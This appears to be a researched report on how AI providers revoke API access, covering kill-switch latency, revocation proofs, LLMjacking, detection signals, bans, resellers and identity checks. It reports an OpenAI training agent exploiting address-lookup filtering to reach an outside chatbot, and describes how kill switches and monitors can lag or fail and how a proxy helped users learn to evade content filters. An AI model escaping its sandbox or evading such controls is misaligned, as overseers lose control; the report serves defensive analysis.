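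*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard for keys that would make every leaked credential "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". The sixty seconds start when someone finds the leak, so they cover decision and revocation but not detection. A key that is still "dying" after sixty seconds also meets the target, and an older Google key can take 23 minutes to stop working.

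Deciding whether to cut off a caller can take longer than any other step, even when detection works well. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a weakness in the filtering of internet address lookups to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, partly because it hadn't stopped automatically, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

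OpenAI had set targets for these stages the month before. TechSpot reported that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could dismiss the alert as a false alarm within another 30 minutes. In September the alert came on time, but the pause came about two hours late.

### Checking on every call

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs, such as training experiments, evaluations and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system doesn't cover customers' calls to the API.

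The 35 seconds can't serve as an estimate of how quickly OpenAI could cut off a stolen API key. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's customer-facing systems are more centralised and already have their own means of taking down a model. OpenAI did not say how long those take, and taking down a model is different from cutting off one caller. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published nine days after the Control Room announcement, also treats research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to outside customers as three stages with different protections.

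The design is still a useful example of central checking. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a job ID from Control Room. The job sends this ID with each request to an inference engine, which is a running copy of a model. The engine checks with Control Room and answers only if the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks its ID as terminated in Control Room. Every engine, whichever model it runs, will then refuse the job's requests.

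OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. A faulty experiment might fail to respond to an instruction to stop, but it can't get output from an engine that rejects its requests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running. If the job has already begun executing a script the model wrote, rejecting the next request presumably won't stop the script.

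The 35-second delay comes from a cache. Engines briefly store a job's permission because Control Room could not handle a check for every request. If a job sends five requests a second to one engine, storing each answer for 35 seconds replaces 175 checks with one. However, a terminated job may continue until the engine checks again. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, which would mean either checking every request or sending each stop order to all engines at once.

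Central checking also slows each request, though this matters less for a model than for many other services. A check within one data centre typically takes a few milliseconds at most, and one across an ocean takes perhaps a fifth of a second. A user who is already waiting several seconds for an answer will hardly notice the delay. It is harder to decide what to do when the checking service breaks down.

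If Control Room stops working, whether through a bug or tampering, the engines refuse every request until it returns. Diario TI reports that this already applied to all research jobs with frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that the remaining research jobs were due to follow within days. OpenAI also searches continually for engines started without the check, because a terminated job could use any one of them to bypass it.

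A system that fails open admits everyone while the checking service is down. Web browsers have often done this when they couldn't reach the service that reports revoked certificates, because failing closed would have blocked many harmless websites. But an attacker with a revoked credential may be able to get back in by overloading the checking service. If the system fails closed, an attacker can overload the same service to shut out every legitimate caller.

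Failing closed is fairly easy for a research laboratory to justify, because an outage interrupts some researchers' work for an afternoon, while an uncontrolled agent could do much more damage. A provider with millions of customers has a harder choice, because a fault in one checking service would stop all those customers' software at once. One compromise is to rely on the last known answer for each caller for a few minutes, then start refusing requests. The provider can also treat requests differently depending on what they could do. During an outage, the travel company's agent might still answer questions about fares but be unable to cancel bookings.

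### Proving that a revocation has taken effect

Some specifications require revocation to be immediate. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sets rules for giving agents access to an application's tools, requires that revoking a key take effect immediately at every endpoint. The gateway must also log each refusal with a fixed reason code, which would avoid the confusion of Google's "UNKNOWN" label. But the specification assumes that all outside traffic passes through a single gateway under the operator's control. An operator with many gateways can order an immediate revocation without knowing whether it has taken effect.

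Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, examine what evidence would settle the matter. They study the gateways between an agent and its tools, but a model API with many servers has the same problem. They divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in its queue |
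| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the credential and sent back a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has gone through any gateway during a fixed period afterwards |

An administrator's console might reasonably report success at any of the first four stages, although none of them shows that even one gateway has changed its behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove this by comparing two revocations with identical records up to C3. Every gateway refuses the credential in the first, but in the second, the link to one gateway has failed and it still accepts calls. Anyone who sees only those records has to judge both revocations the same way, and would be wrong to call the second "complete".

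They then created such a failure on 16 rented servers. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocation notices to two receivers, each meant to forward them to four gateways. The researchers blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways but left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, so it appeared delivered from Keycloak's side. A test program then made 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database entry. The four gateways that had received the notice refused all 113 of their calls, while the other four accepted all 112 of theirs, and every accepted call took effect.

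The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 more on a second set of servers. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call. The share of accepted calls, 49.78%, doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers chose which gateways to isolate and how many calls each would get. The experiment does show that the delivery record can look normal while some gateways still accept calls from a revoked caller.

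In another test, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini worked through ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. When the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 further calls the agent made across 20 runs. When the receivers stored the notice but it did not reach the gateways, the agent made 344 calls across another 20 runs. All of them went through, and they produced 145 changes to files or databases.

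Liu and colleagues propose collecting a receipt from every gateway and also checking the files and databases independently for forbidden changes. They tested three rules for deciding whether a revocation was complete on eight cases, and in only one case was it actually complete. Treating a stored notice as proof gave seven false reports of success, and treating a full set of receipts as proof gave five. The combined check gave none, but this is weak evidence because they designed both the cases and the check. The check also covers only the gateways on the operator's list, and only for the period the operator watched. It can't reveal an unlisted gateway, so OpenAI's system also needs its searches for unregistered engines.

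Sending revocation notices by more than one route reduces the number of calls accepted after a revocation, but takes more messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways, blocked 20% of the notices and compared several ways of recovering. When gateways regularly checked a shared log, each accepted an average of about 51 calls after the revocation. Pushing notices to the gateways, with a separate repair route for any that missed them, reduced this to 0.9 calls but took eight messages per gateway. With half of the notices blocked, pushing with repair still kept the average to 1.7 calls, but it took 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 the researchers had set in advance.

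A gateway that is completely cut off can't receive an order to block a caller, no matter how many times the order is sent. The operator can prepare for this only by giving each gateway short-lived permission that has to be renewed. A gateway that loses contact will then reject all calls, including those from legitimate callers, once its permission runs out.

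## How can an operator tell which callers are illegitimate?

Before a provider can cut off a caller, somebody has to decide that the caller is illegitimate, and the credential is little help with that. Suppose a model starts receiving requests to write phishing emails, sent with the travel company's API key. The gateway lets the requests through because the key is valid. A thief may have copied the key, a visitor may have got the booking site's chatbot to pass the requests on, or somebody at the company may be sending them deliberately.

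Authentication gives the same result in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If a thief has the key, the company is a victim and needs a new key. If the chatbot is at fault, a new key won't help, because the company will install it in the same faulty program. If the company is responsible, the provider has to close the account, since a customer who can create one key can create another.

People can misuse a company's chatbot without breaking in. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found people manipulating customer support chatbots into writing code for them. In such cases the company's software, server and certificate are all genuine, and the only thing wrong is the visitor's text.

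ITPro reported that Bocek also wanted identity controls to decide which prompts reach a model. This works when a rule can judge a request without reading it. For example, the provider could bar the booking software from generating images, and the bar would also apply to anyone who stole its key. But a phishing email and a booking confirmation are both short, polite text, so the provider would have to read them to tell them apart and couldn't rely on the sender's identity.

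Identity is more useful for deciding how much to allow. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security practitioners its most permissive models for cyber work. The provider might therefore answer a verified practitioner's question about a software flaw but refuse the same question from a stranger. It still has to screen the questions that practitioners ask. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that members must sign in with passkeys or physical security keys, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. A criminal who still manages to take over a member's account gets the member's privileges.

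### Stolen access to models

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense. The cloud security company Sysdig says it coined the name in May 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) gives the latest figures and draws on cases that Google's incident response business, Mandiant, handled that year. Charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and some organisations lost as much as $1 million before they revoked access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

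Thieves get credentials in fairly ordinary ways, such as searching public code for keys. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes malware that copies unencrypted keys from the settings files of developers' AI tools. One group ran a fake portal for joining a community of model users and tricked visitors into pasting in an active access token, which let the group in without a password or a second login step.

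A thief may test a stolen key with requests too small to set off an alert. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had no AI service running, and the intruders used stolen cloud access to switch one on. So a company that has never used a hosted model can get a large bill for one.

Many thieves resell the access they steal. Help Net Security describes a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think the service can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

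Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike recorded a much faster burst in May 2026, when an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before rate limits took effect. At that rate, about 1,600 requests a second, a key that keeps working for five seconds after deletion could let through about 8,000 requests.

Some attackers don't need a credential because the model server accepts requests from anyone, so its operator has no identity to revoke. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security, an AI security company, put decoy AI servers on the internet and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The attackers were looking for weaknesses such as open servers of this kind.

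### Keys that Google told developers to publish

Nobody had to steal the Google keys that gained access to Gemini, because Google had instructed developers to paste their Maps keys into web pages. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Truffle Security's researchers found the keys by searching the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The keys' owners included banks, security companies and Google itself.

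One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers used it to request a list of Gemini models, and Google's server returned one. With a key like this, an outsider could also use up the owner's quota and block the owner's legitimate use of Gemini.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug on 2 December after seeing examples from its own sites. By 12 December, Google had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. It was still working on the underlying cause in early February, shortly before Truffle Security published the finding.

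A stranger who copied one of these keys had a genuine credential that Google's system accepted for Gemini. The only clue was that a key used for years to load maps in visitors' browsers was now being used to query a language model. Google also committed to searching for leaked keys and blocking them. This is a good approach because it can work before a thief makes the first call, but it works only for keys that leak where Google can find them.

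### How Microsoft cut off Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

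According to the complaint, the group's users typed image prompts into a program called de3u. A proxy server forwarded each request to Microsoft with a stolen key, formatted to look like a genuine call. The program also tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting prompts, and it reported which prompts the filters had rejected so the group could learn how to get around the filters. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

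The group was detected through the content it generated, since the keys were valid and the calls looked normal. But three of the users Microsoft later traced didn't appear to have made anything prohibited. A classifier that detects only harmful images would have missed them, although they were using the same stolen access.

Microsoft revoked the group's access and added safeguards, according to the security news site teiss. That alone wouldn't have kept out a group that could steal more keys, so Microsoft also targeted the proxy network by suing in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court's orders allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the seizure disrupted the service and that some members began to blame one another. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared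 to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Nearly five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. Microsoft could have replaced a stolen key in minutes, but needed time to find out who was behind the proxy. Microsoft said publicly that the group got the keys by collecting exposed credentials from public sources, but said in its complaint that the precise method is unknown for some of them.

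### Signals of misuse

A single call from a thief usually looks like any other call. Operators therefore look for patterns, which requires keeping some record of what callers have done.

| Signal | What looks suspicious | What it misses | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Calls from a country where the customer has no staff or servers | A thief who rents a server in the customer's usual region | Past internet addresses |
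| Client software | A program or version that the customer has never used | A thief who imitates the customer's software | Technical details sent with each request |
| Volume | A sudden rise in requests or spending | Small thefts, and large ones spread over many keys | Daily or hourly totals, without the prompts |
| Timing | Heavy use when the customer is normally idle | Thieves who keep the same hours, and customers who are busy all day | Several weeks of request times |
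| Content classifiers | Prompts or outputs that break the provider's rules | Stolen access used for harmless work | Prompts and outputs, if a person is to check the result |
| Links between accounts | Unrelated customers who share an address, device or payment card | Groups that use separate ones for each account | Sign-up, payment and connection records, including those of closed accounts |

Location is a better signal of legitimacy for people than for software. In ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, Allan Juma of the security company ESET recommends an immediate review if somebody uses a South African company's account from China or Cambodia and no staff member is working there. But a booking site might legitimately run on servers in five countries and move between them. Client software is probably the weakest signal, because callers describe their own software. De3u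 shows how easily a thief can imitate genuine calls.

An unusual rise in volume can reveal a careless thief. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who uses two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one who automates less might go unnoticed. Resellers avoid such spikes by spreading their customers over many accounts. Sysdig found one proxy with 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. If such a proxy spread 110,000 requests a day evenly over its keys, each key would carry 2,000. A company that normally sends 40,000 a day would see a 5% rise, which it could easily attribute to a busy week.

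The provider can detect the misuse more easily than any of the 55 victims, because it can see one server calling with the keys of 55 unrelated companies. A reseller can hide this pattern by sending the calls from different addresses. The pattern also produces false alarms, since a software agency may legitimately run programs for dozens of clients from one server.

Even giving each program its own identity can help a thief hide. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits. Because each account was short-lived, an operator had to add up usage across all of the customer's accounts to see the theft. Mandiant also advises companies to watch for changes to their AI accounts and services. This should produce fairly few false alarms, because most companies don't often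 create administrators or switch on a new AI service.

Classifiers need the most sensitive records. Microsoft's filters check prompts and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at four levels of severity. A separate system monitors how often each customer's requests contain harmful material, and how severe it is. According to its complaint, Microsoft stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this monitoring, and let its reviewers see only those the system had flagged.

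Customers with confidential data could apply to turn this monitoring off, in which case Microsoft stored nothing. That is reasonable for a hospital protecting its patients' records. But if somebody steals the hospital's key, reviewers have no stored prompts to examine, and the provider has to rely on signals such as location and volume. Longer retention would make slow misuse easier to find but would also leave more private material for an intruder to steal.

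### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,001 |

The detector flags 10,989 accounts, and only 990 of them, or 9%, are malicious. A provider that cut off every flagged account would shut out about ten innocent customers for each malicious one. Innocent accounts are so common that even a tiny error rate wrongly flags thousands of them.

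Catching the last ten malicious accounts would hardly change the percentage of flagged accounts that are malicious. To raise it to half, the provider would have to cut its false alarm rate to about one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the example.

The same detector does much better against common kinds of abuse. If a million of the 10 million accounts were malicious, it would correctly flag 990,000 and wrongly flag 9,000, so 99% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. A provider might reasonably use it to remove mass-produced fake accounts automatically, but not to find a handful of people trying to build a weapon.

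Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares this with figures from Anthropic's January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 updates. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
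|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Only 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 ended in reinstatement, but more may have been mistaken, because about 97% of banned users didn't appeal. Some of them were surely guilty, while others may have decided that a free account wasn't worth the trouble. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the ones that people did appeal, about 1.2 million users would have lost their accounts by mistake. The real number is probably well below that, because innocent users have more reason to appeal, but nobody outside the company can say how far below.

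The rise in successful appeals is harder to dismiss. The share of users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%, but their success rate roughly tripled. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or became more willing to reverse bans.

A ban also doesn't prove that a user was malicious. Anthropic's 2026 updates list breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries among the grounds for action, so the ban total may include people who only logged in from an unsupported country. This wider list of grounds doesn't explain the jump in bans, because it already appeared in the January update, before the jump.

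### When should a person review a cut-off?

If checking a flagged account takes ten minutes, checking the 10,989 accounts in the example would take one reviewer about 1,830 hours, or most of a year. A large provider could easily do that once, but if the detector flagged as many accounts every day, the provider would need about 230 reviewers. Checking 11.4 million bans in six months would take about 1,800 people working full time, so a provider that bans on this scale presumably leaves most decisions to software.

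Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judged 95% of the flagged accounts correctly, they would cut off about 940 malicious accounts and 500 innocent ones. This is far better than cutting off all 10,989, but about a third of the accounts cut off would still be innocent. Appeals are therefore still needed even when a person has approved every ban.

Waiting for a person to review a stolen key can be expensive. The victim of Jet Night's supplier lost roughly $2,000 a minute, so a half-hour review would have cost about $60,000. The provider could instead have software immediately slow the key to the customer's normal rate, then ask the customer whether the extra requests are genuine before permanently deleting the key. A false alarm would slow the customer's requests for half an hour.

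Microsoft's complaint describes a slower process for suspected abuse. Employees may review flagged material, and once they have confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but Microsoft can suspend access if the abuse is severe or continues. This is fair to a customer whose chatbot has a fault, because an immediate suspension would also shut out every traveller using the site. It works less well when a key is stolen, because the thief can keep using it until the victim reads the email.

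Human judgement matters most when the customer's purpose is unclear. A security researcher and a criminal may send the same prompt about a software flaw, both from accounts with valid credentials and normal traffic, so no signal in the table will distinguish them. A reviewer can look at the account's other work and ask the customer how they plan to use the answer, although a criminal can lie.

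## Can a barred user return under another identity?

If a provider closes somebody's account for using its model to write phishing emails, the ban applies to the account, and that person can open another with a new email address and phone number. Unless the provider recognises a payment card, device or internet address from the old account, it won't link the new one to the ban. The same person can also buy access from a reseller without having an account with the provider.

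### What a new identity costs

Many online services text a code to new users to check that they have a working phone number. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. These prices cover online platforms in general, so they are only a rough guide to AI accounts. The codes do not always work, and when the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, the success rate was 21% with one big seller and more than 90% with another.

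A ban deters somebody from coming back only if a new identity costs more than the access is worth:

**returning pays if the value of access before the next ban > the cost of a new identity**

Resellers make a good example because their prices are public. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a service that collects accounts with free sign-up credit, such as the $100 that AWS offers, and sells access to Claude models through them at 5–15% of the official price. Suppose each new account brings $100 of credit, the reseller charges 10% of the official price, and the identity is its only cost. The reseller then earns $10, minus the cost of the identity, from each account whose credit is fully used.

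| What a new account requires | Cost of the identity | Credit the reseller must use before the ban to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A US phone number | $0.26 | $2.60 |
| A Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $49.30 |
| A person who passes an ID and selfie check | $30 (assumed) | $300 |

If sign-up requires only a US phone number, the provider has to close the account before it has used $2.60 of its credit for the reseller to lose money. With a Japanese number, the provider has until about half the credit is gone. At a cost of $30, the reseller loses money even if the provider never notices, because the account has only $100 of credit. Real sign-ups often require a payment card too, so the actual costs are often higher than the first two rows show.

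How well identity checks work depends heavily on what the access is worth. An account paid for with a stolen card might run up far more than $300 in charges before anyone stops it, and a $30 charge will hardly deter a criminal who expects to make $10,000 from a fraud. Identity checks are therefore better at stopping cheap resale than at stopping people with a serious purpose, whom a provider most wants to keep out.

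### Many users behind one account

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese developers can buy it from "transfer stations" for as little as a tenth of the official price. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains how these resellers work. The customer pays through WeChat or Alipay and changes one setting so that their software sends requests to the reseller's server. The server, which is outside China, forwards each request through one of the reseller's accounts, so Anthropic sees a valid account and an address outside China.

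Few resellers run the whole operation themselves. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and reverse engineers study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. If Anthropic shuts down one reseller, that reseller's suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a new proxy can be running within hours.

The operators of the reseller Poison Claude accidentally exposed a status page showing 881 users. Poison Claude gives each customer an API key, so it could cut off any one of them. The model provider can close only the account that carried the requests, and the reseller can then move that account's users to another account.

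Free software makes it easy to return under another account. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that turn free access to AI products into an API for other programs. Of the 1,588 routes to a model traced across these projects, 19.1% could choose or rotate between accounts. Rotation mainly gets around limits on free use, but it would also keep a service running after a ban on one account. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could check, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, apparently without much effect.

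Chipotlai Max, a project that Hou and colleagues cite from an earlier report, needs no account of its own because it sends programming questions through the customer support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle.

Many resellers' customers are students, researchers and programmers who want a model that is expensive or unavailable where they live. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial APIs in use in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through the official API, but only about 37% through the three resellers the researchers tested in detail. In some of the tests, the answers matched the fingerprint of a different model from the one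 advertised. So a ban may still affect a user who returns through a reseller, because the model could be worse and the service might close without notice.

An attacker who loses an account can go to a reseller or run an open model, which needs no account. Attackers evidently find these options good enough to use. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

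### The extraction campaigns of 2026

The best-documented case of returning after a ban involves companies. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's terms don't let competitors do this with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with it.

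| Laboratory | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

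The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which wouldn't look odd for a single customer. Many of the prompts also looked harmless. A typical one was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same groups on their own platforms.

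Bans did little to stop the laboratories' traffic because they bought access from proxy services that spread requests over many accounts, on Anthropic's API and on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic discovered its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

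These are Anthropic's own findings, and outsiders can't check the metadata. The company uses the same announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Qian also thinks Anthropic and the White House, which made similar accusations in April, were wrong to treat the proxies as something a few laboratories had designed for extraction. In Qian's account, the laboratories are a small part of a much larger market. This fits Anthropic's description of mixed traffic, and it means some requests from the fraudulent accounts may have come from ordinary programmers.

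A barred laboratory may be able to get Claude's answers without sending Anthropic any requests, by buying them from a reseller. A reseller can store every prompt and answer that passes through its server, and some Chinese developers say resellers make their real profit by selling these records. Qian could not verify how common this is.

Anthropic responded partly by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and sharing technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most commonly used to set up fraudulent accounts.

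### Who has to prove an identity?

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025 as a condition of using its more advanced models, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* cover certain products, features, models and programmes. OpenAI may check the business, a person or both. A business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person shows a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie.

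OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a banned customer who wants the same access again needs another person's face and documents. But customers who fail verification keep the access they already had. The check therefore protects only OpenAI's more restricted products, and a banned customer could still reach the rest through a new account.

Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says it may ask when users try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying a business needs the same, plus the company's name, address and registration number.

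Anthropic's privacy policy terms for this data took effect on 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to its Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. Business plans and the developer platform, which includes the API, have separate terms.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region such as China. Suppose a firm in Singapore is 60% owned by a holding company in Dubai, which is wholly owned by a company in Shanghai. The firm isn't eligible, even if its director lives in Singapore and has a valid passport. Anthropic can't learn this from a selfie, so it would have to trace the owners through company records in three countries.

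All these checks cover only the account holder. Neither company instructs a travel company to identify the travellers who use its booking site, so somebody banned for writing phishing emails can try to write more through the site's chatbot. A reseller can also be a properly registered company whose director passes every check.

Providers are stricter with models that are unusually good at hacking. OpenAI has given its specialist model GPT-5.5 Cyber to selected organisations, including British banks, according to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*. Vetting makes it much harder for a banned user to return, because a new identity gets no access until OpenAI approves it. The user has to pass as a bank or a security firm, or find somebody inside one who will share access. The drawback is that a capable researcher without a well-known employer may look much like an impostor.

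### Know-your-customer rules

Banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out computing power. The rules would apply above a threshold set to cover the development of the most advanced models without burdening everyone else. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time, while a government can't cut off access to a chip that somebody has already bought.

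The proposal suits its purpose fairly well, since few customers need enough computing power to train a frontier model. It is harder to apply to people who only send prompts. A threshold low enough to cover a phishing campaign would also cover many ordinary businesses, and a high one would encourage customers to split their use across several accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged 670 exchanges each, so most would probably have stayed under any practical limit.

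Qian objects more broadly that know-your-customer rules assume a provider can connect behaviour to a particular person and deny that person access by suspending an account. Resellers break both assumptions. Each new barrier has also created a market for getting around it. Geographical blocking increased demand for VPNs, and phone checks increased demand for SIM farms. Qian argues that a terrorist could use the same methods as a programmer who wants cheap tokens.

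This is a good argument against relying on identity checks alone, but it doesn't show they are useless. Raising the price of an identity from $0.26 to $30 would have ruined the reseller in the example above. A law could also require business customers to identify their own users and cut off those the provider reports. Legitimate resellers would probably comply, because they have contracts and a company to lose. But transfer stations would not, since they already break providers' terms and, according to Qian, usually operate in China without the registration the law requires.

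### Proving that an account belongs to one person

A provider can keep a banned user out without knowing their name, as long as it can tell that a new applicant is the same person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. Each service the holder signs up to receives a different pseudonym, which stays the same on every visit.

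Suppose a provider allows one account per pseudonym and bans the person who wrote the phishing emails. The provider can enforce the ban without seeing a passport, because the person's credential will produce the same pseudonym even if they sign up with a new email address and phone number.

The privacy protection also limits a ban to one service. Because different services can't match their pseudonyms, somebody whom Anthropic bans can go to OpenAI with a clean record. Anthropic now shares evidence about fraudulent accounts with other companies, but it couldn't do this with pseudonyms that work only on its own service. If a provider accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might also be able to get five pseudonyms. The credential proves only that its holder is a person, so it doesn't show who owns a company or who is behind a business customer's chatbot.

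People can also sell or lend their credentials. Worldcoin scans people's irises to verify that each is a unique person, and Qian reports that dealers collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30. A credential that expires or requires a new face scan would be less useful to a buyer, but honest users would have to verify themselves more often.

Okta recommends a simpler step, requiring a passkey (a login credential tied to a person's device) at sign-up. Okta had not seen a passkey used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, and it expects passkeys to make automated mass registration uneconomic. But Okta sells passkey support, and criminals have had little reason to find a way around passkeys because few services have required them at sign-up. Okta accepts that a determined person could still create an account by hand.

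### Privacy, exclusion and rented faces

Anthropic's policy allows it to collect an image of a user's ID, a photo or video of their face, and a template of their facial geometry. Many users objected when Anthropic announced these terms, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Persona, the outside company that runs the checks, stores the ID and selfie images. Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them, and it says it won't use them to train models. Not making copies reduces the number of places the images could leak from, but a leak would do much longer-lasting damage than a leaked API key, because people can't replace their faces.

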